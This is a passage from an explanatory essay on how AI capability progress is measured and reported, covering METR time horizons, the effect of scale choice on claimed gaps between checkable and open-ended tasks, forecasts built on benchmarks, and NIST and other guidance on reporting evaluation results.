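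Lewis thinks the time humans need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a raw score about six percentage points higher. A METR employee who replied to *How to game the METR plot* gives a similar account, saying that the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length and that raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate.

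The choice of scale matters a great deal for claims about the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. Suppose a model passes 60% of a set of checkable tasks and 30% of a set of open-ended ones, and that its successor passes 90% and 60%:

| Measure of the gap | Older model | Newer model | The gap has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between success rates | 30 points | 30 points | Stayed the same |
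| Checkable success rate divided by open-ended | 2.0 | 1.5 | Narrowed |
| Open-ended failure rate divided by checkable | 1.75 | 4.0 | Widened |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.25 | 1.79 | Widened |

All four calculations are correct. A user who has to repair failures may care most about failure rates, while one who wants as many finished tasks as possible may care most about success rates. But the claim that "the gap is widening" is ambiguous unless the writer names the measure.

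The same problem affects claims that progress has sped up. METR's set combines very short, single-step tasks with longer tasks that have many steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% adds five percentage points on a one-step task, but it raises success on a task with ten independent steps from 35% to 60%. Lewis suggests that progress could therefore seem to accelerate as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis also suggests that the Epoch index may have a similar flaw, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

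If Lewis is right, Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated on three measures but not on WeirdML V2 is weaker evidence that progress on checkable and open-ended tasks has diverged. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so it has no joins between benchmarks where a false acceleration could appear. Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive, since the index may already correct for sharper benchmarks.

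Some comparisons don't need equal units. If the same graders prefer a new model's reports to an old model's, the new model is better at those reports by the graders' standard. Rescaling a test's scores also doesn't change how many months one system takes to match another's score on that test. A quantity can also matter for its own sake. Naam's ratio of 33 is a legitimate ratio of task lengths, but it doesn't mean that agents are 33 times less capable at work than on tests.

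In the comments on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader argues that the Epoch index and the time horizon express the same progress in different units, so a straight line on one and an exponential curve on the other don't conflict. Another notes that temperature also lacked an obviously correct scale for a long time, and recommends narrower questions, such as how likely a system is to solve a particular kind of week-long problem. Lewis largely agrees with both. He considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because people already know why money and jobs matter. Even these are risky to extrapolate. One commenter notes that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

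### Forecasters, critics and evaluators

Checkable tasks give forecasters the longest and most consistent series of measurements to extrapolate from. The AI 2027 forecast, which imagined very rapid progress towards superhuman AI, used METR's time horizon as the main input to its timeline, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. The case for this approach is that a large error in the level of the horizon only shifts the predicted date. In April 2026, Lee calculated that if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months, models would manage week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. A horizon that started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in January 2027 and 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, around the end of that August.

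Those dates apply to tasks like METR's, and Lee himself expects the abilities testers can measure to diverge from the ones people care about. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that such forecasts have done more to spread unwarranted confidence than to reduce ignorance.

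Critics such as Naam and Witkin put evidence from real work first. That evidence reflects missing context, awkward software and the effort of supervision, which all affect usefulness, but it arrives slowly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, results from six months ago come from models with less than a third of the present horizon. People also need time to learn what to delegate, so a low success rate at work can reflect inexperienced users or poor tools. Real-world evidence deserves the most weight in claims about present usefulness, but less in claims about what next year's models will do.

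Evaluators who run the tests tend to be more cautious about them than either side. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as "one piece of evidence, rather than as decisive". That is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how much each piece should count. One way to decide is to ask how likely the result would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that a model can do a certain programmer's job, and assumes these invented probabilities:

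| Result | Probability if the model can do the job | Probability if it can't | New probability that it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a coding benchmark | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| Low score on a coding benchmark | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| Successful month-long trial | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Failed month-long trial | 40% | 95% | 10% |

Benchmarks are often better at ruling out the claim that a model can do a whole job than at establishing it. A high score is weak evidence for the claim, because most models that can't do the job would get one too, but a low score is strong evidence against it, because a model that could do the job would rarely score so badly. A successful trial of the job is strong evidence that the model can do it. A failed trial counts against the model less than a low benchmark score does, since a capable model might fail because of poor instructions or missing access. For the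 claim that a model can find a new proof at all, checkable results are better at establishing the claim than at ruling it out, because one checked success is enough.

Fast progress on checkable tasks is compatible with frequent failures inside a company, so part of the dispute disappears once each side states its claim. The two sides still disagree about whether judgment improves as fast as performance on checkable tasks. A forecaster can allow for either answer by giving two dates. At the rate METR measures, reaching a horizon ten times as long would take about a year, but it would take two years if progress on the work in question is half as fast.

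### Guidance on reporting results

Most published scores lack the details that a reader needs to weigh them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published result lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting setting. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%.

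Official guidance is recent and mostly covers automatic tests. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice introducing draft practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automatic benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers sent NIST their findings on how reliably agents perform.

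Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and gives more detail about elicitation. It says evaluators should try out prompts on two to five tasks, tune their set-up on a separate group, and report results only from tasks they haven't looked at. They should also compare automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample, and can use that comparison in methods such as prediction-powered inference. The guidance warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that machines can score easily. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results, expert assessment of professional work or studies of how much AI helps people, so it leaves out much of the evidence on open-ended tasks.

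NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common reports mix up different kinds of performance and misstate uncertainty. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, always passing 60 of them and always failing the other 40. Its score on those tasks is exactly 60%. As an estimate for similar tasks, 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points, but treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give 1.5. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the underlying NIST report, recommend explicit statistical models that separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task.

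*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a card on which evaluators first state what a higher score should mean. An average score differs from an estimate of how well a model has mastered particular skills, even if both are calculated from the same answers. Reuel and colleagues try to make reporting easier by filling in their cards automatically from published sources, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. Only the evaluator can supply details that the tool finds missing.

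NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments and gather evidence from actual use. This suits a company deciding whether to adopt a system, but assessments that differ between organisations will be hard to compare.

A report that claims something about capability, and not only about a score, should state:

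- the exact claim, including how often the system must succeed and how much human help it may have;
- the model version, tools, budget, number of attempts and safeguards;
- how the evaluators chose the tasks, and which parts of the claimed work they left out;
- who or what graded the results, and how often experts disagreed with the grader in a random audit;
- how people did on the same tasks under the same grader, and how well those people knew the work;
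- the margin of error, based on the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs;
- which result would have counted against the claim.
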